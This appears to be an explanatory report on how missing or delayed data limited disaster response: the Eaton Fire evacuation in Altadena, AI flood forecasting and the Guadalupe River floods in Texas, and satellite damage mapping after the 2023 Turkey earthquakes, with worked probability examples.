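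A model can still be useful despite these serious limits. For much of the night, the fire that later destroyed west Altadena was burning on wild slopes, where the models do apply. Without corrections, the predictions would have covered a wide range of outcomes, but a commander deciding whether to evacuate a neighbourhood needs only a rough probability that the fire will reach its streets. The second limit is harder to overcome, because no model could have shown how far into town the fire would burn.

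Satellite maps were the most promising source. FireGuard, a National Guard programme, uses thermal images from satellites and drones to map the hottest parts of a fire every 15 to 45 minutes, though it doesn't predict where the fire will go. Its maps show the fire spreading west across the mountainside before 10 p.m., more than four hours before commanders heard about it on the radio, and coming down into Rubio Canyon by 1:34 a.m. Citygate used these maps to reconstruct the night, but the commanders didn't have them. Some of the information they lacked therefore existed but hadn't reached them, which is much easier to fix than problems caused by wind and smoke.

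Weather stations recorded the wind shift at Rubio Canyon at 11:20 p.m., but the data did not reach the command post. Each unit leader knew only how the wind felt where they stood.

Observers on the ground could see very little. At 12:56 a.m., the operations section chief, who directs the crews in the field, filmed conditions about a mile east of Lake Avenue. The video shows visibility of perhaps 50 to 75 yards, while the main fire was on a ridge 1,200 feet above.

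The remaining information came from the public's 911 calls, which the dispatch centre forwarded to the operations section chief from about 10:15 p.m. because it had no spare crews to send. Between 1 and 2 a.m. crews were dealing with about 30 burning structures, and a request for help at a new address arrived every two minutes on average. The section chief had to decide which addresses would get a fire engine while managing the eastern side of the fire. Someone doing both jobs has no time to notice that the addresses are moving west.

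The fire department has since started using FireGuard. It is also testing satellite images from the company OroraTech, partly to track embers when aircraft cannot fly, according to the Los Angeles County Fire Department's *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026). These tools will help only if the images reach the command post. During the January fires, power cuts shut down cell towers, as LAist's *LA County report on Eaton and Palisades fires finds failings* reports, and most emergency software stops working without an internet connection.

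### How far a fire can get ahead of its map

Even a map that arrives is out of date. If a fire can advance at speed v, and the map is t hours old, the edge may be as far as

d = v × t

beyond the line on the screen. Suppose that the fire can move at 2 mph. This is an assumed speed, and the last column assumes that nobody knows which way the fire is heading.

| Age of the observation | How far the edge may have moved | Area around one point on the edge that may have burned |
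|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.5 miles | 0.8 square miles |
| 45 minutes | 1.5 miles | 7 square miles |
| 7 hours 24 minutes | 14.8 miles | 690 square miles |

When a map is three times as old, the area where the fire could be is nine times as large. Knowing the wind rules out most of that area, which is why the missing weather data mattered. The last row is the time from the helicopter coordinator's final report to the radio message at 2:18 a.m., and an observation that old is almost useless for locating the fire.

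According to an account of the fire published by Los Angeles County, the phrase "The fire is moving east" spread on social media during the night and made some Altadena residents less willing to leave. The phrase was true of one side of the fire, but it included no time or place, so readers could not tell that it didn't apply to them.

The fire front often moved much more slowly than 2 mph. At 3:53 a.m. it was about two blocks east of Lake Avenue, and 80 minutes later it was only one block west of the avenue. But embers travel much faster, and Citygate modelled them landing up to a mile ahead of the fire at 2 a.m. A front moving at 2 mph covers 1.5 miles in 45 minutes. If embers also start fires a mile ahead of it, a 45-minute-old map may leave out houses burning 2.5 miles beyond the fire line it shows.

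An evacuation also takes time to organise and carry out. To get people out before the fire arrives, a commander has to act while it is still at least

v × (age of the map + time to issue the order + time for people to leave)

away. With a 45-minute-old map, the 67 minutes that the western orders took, and an assumed hour for people to leave, the total is 172 minutes. At 2 mph, that is 5.7 miles. Replacing the 45-minute-old map with a 15-minute-old one would reduce the distance by 1 mile. Issuing the order in 10 minutes instead of 67 would reduce it by 1.9 miles. On these figures the county would gain more from software that turns a decision into an alert quickly than from better satellite coverage.

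### Did anyone propose evacuating the west before midnight?

Two consulting firms, McChrystal Group and Citygate, have reviewed the evacuation alerts for the county, and they interpret the evening's events differently. McChrystal Group reported first, in September 2025. Its *Amendment to After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) revised one paragraph of that report after Citygate found new text messages.

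| | McChrystal Group | Citygate Associates |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned by | The county's Board of Supervisors | The county fire department |
| Did anyone propose evacuating the west before midnight? | Field staff recall proposing it and commanders do not. The text messages do not confirm it | No evidence could verify it. The messages were about Sierra Madre, in the east |
| Were the western orders late? | Unclear authority and outdated policies hampered the alerts, though the orders went out before the main front crossed Lake Avenue | No. Commanders acted as soon as they knew that the fire was moving west |

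The dispute is about a six-minute phone call between the operations section chief and the incident commander at about 11:24 p.m. In the original review, fire department staff in the field remembered suggesting evacuation orders for the whole Altadena foothills, as far west as La Cañada. Right after the call, the operations chief texted the commander two zone numbers, followed by the words "All along the foothill". Both zones are in Sierra Madre and had received evacuation orders at 11:08. Citygate concluded that the call had been about Sierra Madre, and argued that a person whose request had been misunderstood would have raised it again.

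The texts are better evidence than anyone's memory of a chaotic night. But they record only what the two officers wrote down, and the officers could have discussed more than two zones in a six-minute call. After seeing the texts, McChrystal Group held another interview and amended its paragraph, which still says that field staff recall making the suggestion, but the group did not change any of its findings. Nobody can now establish what the officers said.

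A decision aid that recorded each proposed evacuation, the time, and the commander's decision would have resolved this uncertainty. It would also have shown the commander an unanswered proposal while there was still time to act on it.

### Were the orders late?

How much warning the orders gave depends on what counts as the fire's arrival. Citygate used the main front, which was across Lake Avenue by 5:13 a.m., 1 hour 48 minutes after the 3:25 orders. But a house in the west was burning at 12:55, two and a half hours before the orders, and a police officer reported an entire street there on fire at 2:33. Spot fires also burn down houses, so using the main front is a generous way to measure the warning.

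The California State Auditor looked at how close the fire was when alerts went out. *Audit Finds Delayed Alerts in Palisades, Eaton Fires* (2026) reports that all 19 deaths occurred in nine groups of zones that received phone alerts only when the fire was within half a mile or had already arrived. At 2 mph, a fire covers half a mile in 15 minutes. The auditors did not establish that late alerts caused any deaths, and they accepted that the fire's rapid spread, the wind and the lack of information from the air made it hard to tell which areas were in danger.

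Critics have criticized both of the county's reviews. Thomas Cova, a geographer at the University of Utah who studies emergency management, told Jarvie in *Report criticizes L.A. County wildfire response* that McChrystal Group had not explained why the alerts took so long. Dispatchers had received at least 14 reports of fire in west Altadena before the first evacuation order. Art Botterell, a former state emergency official, said that such reviews recommend narrow technical improvements and leave the management structure alone. Castleman, Ellis and Toohey write in *LA County outlines multiple breakdowns that prevented timely evacuations* that the review also "seemed to downplay" how early the fire threatened west Altadena. The county partly concedes the critics' point in *Eaton & Palisades Fires After-Action Reviews and Reports*, which explains that such a review is not meant to investigate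 or assign blame.

Citygate's "no failure" finding drew more anger. Joy Chen, who leads a network of fire survivors, said her own alert had come at 5:45 a.m. The residents' group Altadena for Accountability objected that the firm had relied heavily on fire department insiders, Hey SoCal reports. All 14 people Citygate interviewed worked for the fire department, the sheriff or the emergency management office, though it checked their accounts against phone records and dispatch logs and read residents' published recollections. Citygate had also reviewed the 2018 Woolsey Fire, after which the county hired it to make sure its recommendations were put into practice, according to Jarvie.

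Citygate makes a good case that the commanders did not know the fire was moving west until 2:18 a.m. Its case that they could not have known is weaker, because its own timeline includes a lot of evidence that had already reached some part of the emergency services. Botterell told the Los Angeles Times that pleading ignorance and blaming poor intelligence are "traditional deflections".

A separate review for the governor by the Fire Safety Research Institute found that no single failure explained the devastation (Becker, 2026, *No single failure explains the devastation of the LA fires, report finds*). The institute's earlier timeline showed fire spreading west by 9:30 p.m., according to the Los Angeles Times. The state attorney general is still investigating whether the historically Black western part of the town received worse treatment. Citygate found no sign that race, age or income had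 influenced the commanders' decisions.

### What a decision aid should have done with the early reports

By 1 a.m., reports from west of Lake Avenue included 911 calls from 10:50 p.m. onwards, the battalion chief's structure fire, an elderly woman asking for help to leave, burning bushes and a burning house. All were open to doubt. None of the places named in the early 911 calls appears in the state's list of damaged buildings, and in its published account Los Angeles County counts the house fire at 12:55 a.m. as the first validated structure fire in the west. Citygate thinks fallen power lines, not embers from the main fire, started most of the fires in Altadena before midnight.

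A decision aid can use doubtful reports without treating them all as true. Suppose it starts the night with a 3% probability that the fire will reach west Altadena by morning, and that a report of fire there is twice as likely if the main fire is on its way as if it isn't. Each independent report then doubles the odds. One report raises them from 3:97 to 6:97, or about 6%, and three raise them to 24:97, or about 20%.

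The three reports may not be independent, though. One gust can bring down several power lines, and three neighbours can call about the same flames. Reports that share a cause, like those from the Nevada seismometers on their shared link, may together provide little more evidence than one. The probability would then still be about 6%, just above the 5% at which an evacuation order was worth giving in the earlier cost-loss example.

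The result depends heavily on the starting probability. If it is 1% instead of 3%, one report raises it only to 2%, and it takes three independent reports to pass 5%. Software trained on past fires might well have started with a low figure, because the same history that falsely reassured the commanders would have lowered its estimate. Land west of Eaton Canyon had not burned since the 1930s, and the state's maps did not class Altadena as a high-hazard area. The 1993 fire also eventually spread on two fronts, but firefighters stopped it before it got deep into the town.

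It would also have needed to consider who was able to report. Most crews were in the east, so most reports came from there. At 12:54 a.m. field personnel advised sending more resources east, which would have produced still more reports from that side. Citygate gives the lack of alarming reports from crews in the west as one reason the commanders focused on the east. But where there are few crews, a lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. To avoid this mistake, an aid would need to compare the number of reports from each area with the number of people there to make them, rather than only count the reports.

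In 65 mph winds, a house fire can spread down a street whatever started it, especially when there are no engines to send. The power-line explanation therefore offers only limited reassurance, even though it suggests that the main fire had not arrived.

By midnight, a useful aid would have mapped the western reports with their times, shown that nobody had seen the fire from the air for five hours, and flagged that the wind had turned towards the town. It would also have suggested an evacuation warning for the west. A warning is not mandatory, so it causes less disruption than an order and makes sense at a lower probability. If a warning causes a fifth as much disruption as an order and prevents half as much loss, the threshold falls from 5% to 2%. After the burning house at 12:55, the case for a full order would have been strong.

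All this is easier to see afterwards. The same software would have flagged places across the whole fire area, and some of its suggestions would have sent people onto dark, smoky roads unnecessarily. Commanders were already debating with cities in the east how many people to displace, and when. An overloaded officer might simply have ignored a stream of weak alerts. Citygate recommends appointing a specialist at the start of any very dangerous fire solely to assess incoming information and advise the commander, and a decision aid would need someone like that to read its output.

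The county has also adopted a rule that requires no AI. When it orders a zone to evacuate, it now warns the adjacent zones, according to the Los Angeles Times. On the night of the fire, the zones just east of Lake Avenue were all under orders by 9:00 p.m. Had the rule existed, the zones just west of the avenue would have been warned more than six hours before their first order. The rule works as a fallback when information is missing because it allows for the possibility that a fire may already have spread beyond where it was last seen.

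### Cameras that look for smoke

California's best-known wildfire AI is used at an earlier stage, to detect fires. ALERTCalifornia, a network run by the University of California San Diego, has more than a thousand cameras on towers and mountaintops. Since 2023 the state fire agency, CAL FIRE, has used software that scans the images for smoke. When the software finds a likely fire, it alerts a dispatch centre, where staff look at the image and decide whether to send crews.

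In 2023 *TIME* magazine reported that the software had correctly identified 77 fires before any 911 call in its first two months. That is encouraging, but calculating an error rate would also require the number of false alerts and the number of fires that the cameras missed or found only after somebody had called.

False alerts matter because the software processes so many images. If 1,000 cameras each supplied one image a minute, it would process 1.44 million images a day. If it mistakenly detected smoke in 1 of every 100,000, staff across the state would have about 14 false alerts a day to check, which is manageable. If dust from a windstorm made these errors ten times as common, staff would have about 144 to check on a day when real fires are most likely and dispatchers are busiest.

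Wind and terrain also cause misses. Strong wind flattens a smoke column and shakes the camera, and a ridge can hide a canyon fire until its smoke rises above the ridge. Once a fire is large, its own smoke can block the view.

Faster detection would have made little difference at the Eaton Fire. Firefighters arrived quickly, about 85 engines, crews and other resources were assigned within the first hour, and the first advisory messages went to residents 33 minutes after the fire began. Commanders lacked a way to track the fire after it was detected, and even a smoke detector with an excellent record can be no help with that.

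### Dividing crews among several fires

Two other fires also needed firefighters. The Palisades Fire had been burning on the other side of the county since the morning, and a third fire broke out in Sylmar at 10:10 p.m. Twenty minutes later the fire department moved the Eaton Fire's incident commander to the Sylmar fire, and another team took over at Eaton. By midnight no more help was available nearby.

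Léonard Boussioux, a researcher at the University of Washington, works on how to divide crews among several fires burning at once. The problem is hard to optimise because a fire's size tomorrow depends on how many crews fight it today, and every crew sent to one fire is unavailable for the others. The number of possible plans grows far too quickly for a person to compare them all.

Such a plan is only as good as the information about each fire. Suppose a commander has four crews to divide between the east and west sides of a fire. In the east, the first crew would save 10 houses, the second 8, the third 5 and the fourth 2. In the west, the crews would save 20, 15, 10 and 5, but only if the fire spreads there. If the chance of that is 20%, the expected numbers of houses saved in the west are 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the best plan sends three crews east and one west.

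Suppose satellite maps would have put the chance at 60%. The western figures then rise to 12, 9, 6 and 3, and the best plan becomes two crews on each side, which saves 39 houses on average, compared with 35 for the old plan. The optimiser made no mistake in either case, but its input didn't show that the 20% came from a side of the fire nobody could see. The crews it sent east would also have supplied more information about the east.

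One way to protect against this is to run the calculation again with a range of probabilities for whatever is out of sight. In this example, the plan changes once the chance of fire in the west passes 33%. A commander who knows that figure can decide whether to send one person up the road to look.

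## Flood forecasting when river gauges and weather feeds drop out

Flood forecasters need to know how much rain has fallen, how much more is coming and how high the rivers are. Satellites, radar and weather models supply the rainfall data, and river gauges the water levels. Any of these sources can drop out during a storm. Google's Flood Hub, a website of AI flood forecasts for much of the world, has a well-documented way to cope with missing weather data. The flood on the Guadalupe River in Texas on 4 July 2025 posed a harder problem, because the water destroyed a gauge that forecasters were relying on.

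### From rainfall to a flood warning

Flood Hub's river model is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward from earlier steps. This is useful because a river's response to a storm depends on the weather of the previous weeks and months. For each river basin, the land that drains to one point on a river, the model takes in about a year of daily weather followed by the forecast for the coming days, along with fixed features such as the basin's size, slope and soil. For each day ahead, it produces a probability distribution of flows rather than a single figure.

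A flow forecast becomes a warning when it passes a threshold, such as the flow that the river exceeds once every two years on average. A separate neural network predicts where the water will go. According to slides by Google (2026), this network takes the forecast at the gauge, as a percentile, and the last recorded value for each patch of land, and gives the probability that the patch will be wet.

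*Flood forecasting with machine learning models in an operational framework* (2021) describes Google's earlier system, which needed live readings from a gauge at every place it forecast. Google's newer model learns from many gauges how different kinds of basin respond to rain, so it can forecast rivers that have no gauge. According to *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* (Matias and Brandt, 2026), it covers more than two billion people in around 150 countries and forecasts up to seven days ahead.

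A model that needs no live gauge readings keeps working when a flood washes the gauges away, but it cannot correct its forecast when a river is already higher than it predicted.

### How accurate the forecasts are

*AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) tested an AI model on extreme floods in basins without gauges. Its forecasts up to five days ahead were about as reliable as same-day estimates from the Global Flood Awareness System, a leading worldwide system, or more so. That could give people several extra days to prepare. But worldwide results are a weak guide to how well the model will forecast any one river, and the comparison was with another global model, not a local forecaster with a working gauge.

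Flash floods are harder to forecast because they develop within hours and often far from any gauge. *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026) describes a separate model for flash floods in urban areas, which Google added in March 2026. The model uses seven days of past weather and a 24-hour forecast to estimate the probability of a flash flood within the next 24 hours in each 20 by 20 km square.

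The model was trained on news reports because there were so few gauge records. In *Introducing Groundsource*, Zlydenko, Mayo and Cohen (2026) used Google's language model Gemini to extract records of 2.6 million floods from the news. In a manual check, 60% of the entries had the right place and time, and 82% were close enough to be useful. News reports are scarce where few people live, so the model covers only squares with more than about 100 people per square kilometre, or roughly 40,000 people per square. A flood in a remote valley can therefore be missing from the data even when every sensor is working.

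Zlydenko and Cohen also scored the flash flood warnings of the US National Weather Service (NWS) on the same grid. The warnings caught 22% of major floods, and 44% of the warnings matched a flood in the news data. The 44% is probably too low, because newspapers don't report every flood. Google's model did about as well in many countries with far less equipment. The comparison ignores much of what makes NWS warnings useful, because it counts a warning for one valley over the next three hours the same as one for a whole 20 km square over a day.

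### Filling the gap left by a missing weather feed

The river model takes weather data from four providers, and any of them can fail. The model reads a year of daily weather, so one missed delivery can leave a blank in its input for 365 days. An ordinary neural network cannot produce a forecast from an input with a blank in it.

Gauch, Kratzert and colleagues (2025), in *How to deal with missing input data*, compared three remedies:

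- **Input replacing** puts a zero wherever data are missing and adds a flag for each missing feed. Without the flag, the network could not distinguish a filler zero from a real measurement.
- **Masked mean** uses a small network to convert each feed into a list of numbers of the same length, then averages the lists that are available. If three feeds gave 40, 50 and 60 at one position in the list, the average would be 50. Without the third feed it would be 45, which is still a reasonable value.
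- **Attention** also averages the lists, but learns how much weight to give each one. The weights can depend on the basin and on which feeds have arrived.

The researchers tested all three on 531 American river basins, using three historical weather datasets as the feeds. They trained each model on data with similar gaps and tested it on ten other years. The main score was the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that is no better than always predicting the river's average flow.

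In the first experiment, each feed was missing at random on 0% to 60% of days. At 60%, all three feeds are missing together on 0.6³, or about 22%, of days. Accuracy fell as the gaps grew, by roughly the same amount for every method on the main score. On a second measure of accuracy, masked mean usually did best. With no data missing, all three methods did about as well as a model that cannot handle gaps.

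The second experiment removed one or two feeds entirely. Accuracy fell further when more feeds were missing, but masked mean and attention came close to models trained on only the remaining feeds. Input replacing tended to do worst. In a third test, one feed was available in only 51 of the basins, and all three methods used it to improve their forecasts there. A national weather service could add its own local data to a global model in the same way.

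Attention was the most flexible method, but it learned to give each feed a weight of about one third, roughly the same as masked mean, which Flood Hub uses. More flexible designs can also lose the guarantee that the network ignores missing entries. *Fault-tolerant shallow recurrent decoders for sparse sensing with missing sensor measurements* (2026), which is not about floods, describes one such design, a learned filter that adapts to the pattern of gaps.

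Losing the fixed basin features can do much more damage. When *Robust Inverse Framework using Knowledge-guided Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) removed all of them from a similar river model, the model's average score fell from 0.704 to 0.491. Estimating the missing features from other data raised the score to 0.669. These features don't disappear during a storm, but for many poorly mapped rivers they were never available.

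The results of Gauch and colleagues are encouraging for ordinary outages, such as a provider's server failing, but less informative about disasters. The three feeds in the tests were of similar quality and described the same weather, so each could replace the others. Live feeds are not always interchangeable. The urban flash-flood model uses four weather products, two that describe rain that has already fallen and two that are forecasts. If both forecasts fail, the model has no information about the coming storm. They may well fail together, because AI weather models usually start from a conventional weather centre's estimate of current conditions. That would be a common-cause failure, like the one involving the shared communications link in Nevada.

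### Does the stated uncertainty widen?

A forecast made from one feed should be less certain than one made from four. Gauch and colleagues scored a single predicted flow for each day, so their results don't show whether the model's range of likely flows widens when data are missing.

The forecast's uncertainty range may not widen enough when feeds drop out. Input replacing and attention both flag missing feeds, but masked mean passes on an average without a count of the feeds that went into it. The network might learn to infer that count from patterns in the average, but nothing in the design ensures that it does.

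Suppose the model forecasts a flow of 600 m³/s, and the river floods a town at 800. With every feed working, the forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100. The flood level is two standard deviations above the forecast, so the chance of a flood is about 2%. Now three feeds fail, and the standard deviation rises to 150. The central forecast is still 600, which looks plausible, but the true chance of a flood is now about 9%. If the model still assumes a standard deviation of 100, it will report 2%. A town using the cost-loss rule with a threshold of 5% would then fail to act when it should.

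To check for this, Google could sort past forecasts by which feeds were missing, then compare the stated probabilities with how often floods followed. With four feeds, there are 15 combinations in which at least one arrives. Large floods are rare, so most groups would contain too few of them for a reliable comparison. A cautious designer might pool all the forecasts with missing feeds and widen their ranges, accepting some extra false alarms.

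### The Guadalupe River on 4 July 2025

The North and South Forks of the Guadalupe River meet at Hunt, a small community in Kerr County, Texas. Summer camps line the banks. Bose, Sharif and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting Discharge Envelope Curves* that the flood there and in neighbouring counties killed 137 people, 119 of them in Kerr County.

The NWS office for Austin and San Antonio issued a flood watch at 1:18 p.m. on 3 July, before the storm. The state's emergency chief said in Connecticut Public's *How good was the forecast?* (2025) that the original forecast was for 4 to 8 inches of rain in the region. The Kerr County Lead, a local news outlet, reported that at 7:10 p.m. a national forecaster told colleagues that storms there could produce more than 3 inches an hour. The heaviest total measured by radar was 10.7 inches, most of which fell in about three hours.

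The warning times below come from the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026). Most of the river levels come from Morris's NWS report, *July 2025 Monthly Hydrologic and Flood Stage Report (E5/E3)* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:14 a.m. | A flash flood warning for central Kerr County, including Hunt, goes to phones |
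| 3:00 a.m. | The river at Hunt reaches flood stage, at about 10 feet |
| 3:33 a.m. | A river flood warning forecasts moderate flooding at Kerrville, 9.5 miles downstream. It does not go to phones |
| 3:39–3:43 a.m. | Forecasters try to call the county's emergency coordinator and the sheriff's office, and reach neither |
| 4:03 a.m. | A flash flood emergency, the most serious alert, goes to phones around Hunt |
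| 5:10 a.m. | The Hunt gauge sends its last reading, 37.52 feet |
| 5:30 a.m. | The North Fork gauge, still working, records its peak of 21.2 feet |
| 5:34 a.m. | A second flash flood emergency goes to phones along the river from Hunt through Kerrville |
| 6:45 a.m. | The river peaks at Kerrville, at 37.48 feet |

At 4:03 the forecasters issued the emergency alert using radar and rain gauges. There was no river gauge on the South Fork above Hunt, where most of the water was coming from, and they could not reach anyone in the county to confirm what was happening. The sheriff's office first reported flooding at 4:35, so waiting for that confirmation would have delayed the alert by about half an hour.

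Even while the Hunt gauge worked, its data lagged behind the river. Readings arrived every 15 minutes with a delay of 6 or 7 minutes, so the newest one could be 22 minutes old. The river rose an average of about a foot every five minutes between 3:00 and 5:10, so the figure on a forecaster's screen could have been more than 4 feet too low.

Kerrville shows that a forecast may not reach the people it concerns. At 3:33, forecasters predicted flooding there, but river flood warnings don't trigger phone alerts. The phone alert came at 5:34, and the Inspector General credits it with 26 minutes of warning, against an NWS goal of 65. According to Morris's record, the river reached flood stage at 5:45, which would cut the warning to 11 minutes. NWS's parent agency objected that the goal applies to averages, and that the office had averaged 99 minutes across 43 flash floods that week. The Inspector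 General replied that an average hides the places that received little warning.

It is unclear whether Flood Hub's river model gave a forecast for the upper Guadalupe that night. Published versions of the model work in daily steps, which are too coarse for a river that rose from flood stage to above its 1932 record in 130 minutes. The urban flash-flood model launched eight months later and would probably still leave out the camps, because it covers only 20 km squares with at least about 40,000 people, and the whole county has only about 53,000.

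### A gauge that stops at the worst moment

The U.S. Geological Survey's *PROJECT ALERT NOTICE (TX) Heavy Rainfall Overnight* (2025), sent at 11:33 a.m. local time on 4 July, lists Hunt as the only gauge not reporting. Crews could not reach it, but they had already repaired the gauge at Kerrville. The notice does not give the time the Kerrville gauge failed.

The river was still rising at a nearly constant rate when the Hunt gauge failed, so Bose and colleagues conclude that the true peak must have been higher than the gauge's last reading, 37.52 feet. Morris's record gives that reading as the crest, though it also lists the gauge as destroyed. From marks the water left on the landscape, the US Geological Survey estimated a peak flow of 8,892 m³/s, about one and a half times the 1932 record.

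Statisticians call data like these "missing not at random", meaning that the chance of losing a value depends on the value itself. In the experiments by Gauch and colleagues, by contrast, a wet day was no more likely to go missing than a dry one. Floods that destroy gauges also distort the historical record. A model trained on the official crest at Hunt would learn that the river stopped rising at the height where the gauge broke.

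A surviving gauge can't always replace a lost one. The North Fork gauge worked throughout, but its highest recorded flow was 1,695 m³/s, less than a fifth of the estimated peak at Hunt. Averaging the remaining inputs works for weather feeds because they all describe the same rain, but the two forks drain different valleys, and the worst of the storm that night was over the South Fork.

A missing reading can be evidence. Suppose a gauge sends readings of 24, 26 and 27 feet at 15-minute intervals, then stops sending. Homes flood at 32 feet. A program that fills gaps with the last known value will show 27 feet for as long as the gauge is down, so the river will appear to have levelled off.

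Before the gauge goes silent, a decision aid puts the chance of a surge past 32 feet at 4%, just below the 5% at which an evacuation would be worthwhile. Assume that such a surge would destroy the gauge before its next reading one time in four, and that without a surge, ordinary faults stop a reading from arriving one time in 200. Once the reading fails to arrive, the chance of a surge is

(0.04 × 0.25) / (0.04 × 0.25 + 0.96 × 0.005) ≈ 0.68.

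One missing reading has raised the probability from 4% to 68%. If ordinary faults were ten times as common, the probability would still rise to about 17%, more than three times the evacuation threshold. A program that drops the gauge from its inputs avoids the misleading flat line, but its estimate stays at 4% because it doesn't use the timing of the failure.

At 5:34 on 4 July, 24 minutes after the last reading from Hunt, forecasters issued an alert warning of "a large and deadly flood wave" moving down the river. They did not take the missing data as a sign of calm, and software needs an explicit rule to avoid that mistake. If a gauge stops reporting while the river is high or rising fast, a simple fallback would be to assume the water is still rising until another source shows otherwise.

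### When the satellite fails instead

The rule needs an exception for failures unrelated to the river. Many US gauges send readings through the weather satellite GOES-19, which failed during another major flood in the same part of Texas in July 2026. NOAA's *GOES-19 All Products and derived products delivered to AWIPS, GRB, PDA, SWPC* (2026) records an outage of just over two days, starting at 3:23 p.m. local time on 15 July. Gauge data returned sooner, on the afternoon of 16 July, according to the U.S. Geological Survey's *PROJECT ALERT NOTICE (TX) Heavy Rainfall & Continued Flooding in Texas* (2026).

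A satellite failure cuts off gauges on calm and flooded rivers alike. In the worked example, the missing reading would then be equally likely with or without a surge, so the probability of a surge would stay at 4%. Software can often recognise a satellite failure because dozens of gauges across several states stop reporting at the same moment. Without this check, a program might report a flood on every affected river.

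Forecasters had other sources during the outage. At 5:30 a.m. on 16 July, the National Weather Service reported in a warning that the Guadalupe had risen 32 feet in 4 hours at Center Point, downstream of Kerrville, so at least some gauge readings were still arriving. NOAA's *GOES West MDS Meso-2* (2026) records that the Austin and San Antonio office obtained close-up images from another satellite a few hours later.

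Two people died in the 2026 flood, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The Upper Guadalupe River Authority had installed six sirens in Kerr County since the previous year, and its new dashboard combined rainfall and river data for emergency managers. Kerrville's mayor said the information had saved lives "without a doubt". He may be right, but this flood was also easier to escape because the rain fell over several days, often in daylight and not on a holiday weekend, and residents remembered the year before.

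By 17 July the US Geological Survey had listed three gauges as under water and a fourth as damaged. While the satellite was down, forecasters would have been unable to tell a submerged gauge that depended on it from a working one, because neither could send data. Gauges that could also send a short status message over the phone network would let forecasters tell the difference, unless the flood had also disabled the phone masts.

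## Damage maps after earthquakes: what satellites and drones cannot see

After an earthquake, responders need to know quickly which buildings have collapsed. Engineers can take weeks to survey a city on foot. A satellite can photograph the whole city in one pass, and software can turn the photographs into a damage map within hours. But a satellite image can arrive sharp, complete and on time and still show only an intact roof where the ground floor has been crushed. Responders may not realize that information is missing, as they would if a broken river gauge stopped sending data.

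### How software grades a building

The usual method has four steps:

1. Software lines up a "before" image and an "after" image of the same place.
2. It outlines each building, or takes the outlines, known as footprints, from an existing map.
3. A neural network compares the two images and gives each pixel or building a damage grade.
4. If the network graded pixels, the software combines those inside each footprint into one result for the building.

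Many of these networks were trained on xBD, a dataset released in 2019. It contains image pairs from 19 disasters, with about 850,000 building outlines, according to *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2026). Each building has one of four grades: no damage, minor damage, major damage or destroyed.

Researchers judge a classifier by its precision, the share of flagged buildings that are damaged, and its recall, the share of damaged buildings that it flags. The F1 score combines the two on a scale from 0 to 1 and is low if either is low. The best models now average about 0.80 across xBD's four damage grades, and recent ones differ by only about 0.01.

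xBD is still the standard benchmark, but newer datasets fill some of its gaps. BRIGHT pairs a "before" photograph with an "after" radar image, because radar works at night and through cloud. DisasterM3 adds more disasters and types of sensor. For drones there is CRASAR-U-DROIDs, which covers 21,000 buildings in 10 disasters, according to Data-Smart City Solutions' *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data*.

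A good benchmark score is weak evidence of how a model will perform in the next disaster. *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition based on BRIGHT. Teams first assessed buildings in new images of disasters from their training data, then in images of a wildfire and a hurricane that were not in it. On a score from 0 to 1 for finding, outlining and grading buildings, the best score fell from 0.513 to 0.182. The team that won the first round scored 0.069 in the second. This is an example of distribution shift, which also weakens statistical guarantees about a model's errors.

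Microsoft's AI for Good Lab now trains a new model for each disaster instead. *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes how an analyst labels some damaged and undamaged buildings in the "after" image, and a small network learns from those labels to mark the rest. Each round takes one to two hours and needs no "before" image. The result for each building is the percentage of its footprint that looks damaged from above, so a building whose ground floor has collapsed under an intact roof could score zero.

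### Turkey, February 2023

Two earthquakes struck southern Turkey and northern Syria on 6 February 2023, and Google's phone alerts badly underestimated the first. Microsoft's lab mapped four Turkish cities for AFAD, the national disaster agency, using images from the first three days. It estimated that 3,849 buildings there were damaged or destroyed (Robinson, Gupta and colleagues, *Turkey Earthquake Report*, 2023). The later HASTE report does not describe how AFAD used the map.

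Copernicus, the European Union's emergency mapping service, used human analysts to map 20 areas using images taken from 7 February onwards. *Integrating post-event very high resolution SAR imagery and machine learning* notes that they worked mostly by city block but mapped some places building by building. Google and the UN World Food Programme produced another AI map.

*The EEFIT Remote Sensing Reconnaissance Mission for the February 2023 Turkey Earthquakes* (Voelker, Milillo and colleagues, 2024) compared several damage maps with the Turkish environment ministry's ground survey of about 1.3 million buildings. The Copernicus map matched the survey on whether a building had collapsed in 96.1% of cases, but it missed 50.3% of the buildings that the survey recorded as collapsed. Overall agreement was high because most buildings were still standing. The survey data were preliminary, and the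 two sources may have defined collapse differently, so some mismatches may not be errors in the map.

Microsoft's damage percentages had a correlation of 0.62 with the Copernicus map but only 0.29 with the ministry's survey (1 would be a perfect match). This could be because both maps missed the same damage, which was not visible from above, although the two comparisons may have covered different buildings.

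*Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage* (Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder, 2025) tested the Microsoft and Google maps on 25 hospitals and 13 dialysis centres. Each map identified three of the seven damaged facilities, a recall of 43%. Microsoft's map flagged five facilities in total, a precision of 60%, and Google's flagged four, a precision of 75%. With only seven damaged facilities in the sample, the true recall could be from about 10% to 82%.

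Even 43% may be too high, because the researchers checked the hospital results against what two people saw in satellite images. Damage invisible from above could not count as a miss. Only the dialysis centres had reports from the ground. Four of them were damaged, and Google's map showed damage at one, while Microsoft's showed none.

Microsoft's method did much better after a tornado in Rolling Fork, Mississippi, in March 2023, with 86% precision and 80% recall against a field survey. This is likely because tornadoes tear off roofs, and satellites can easily see that damage.

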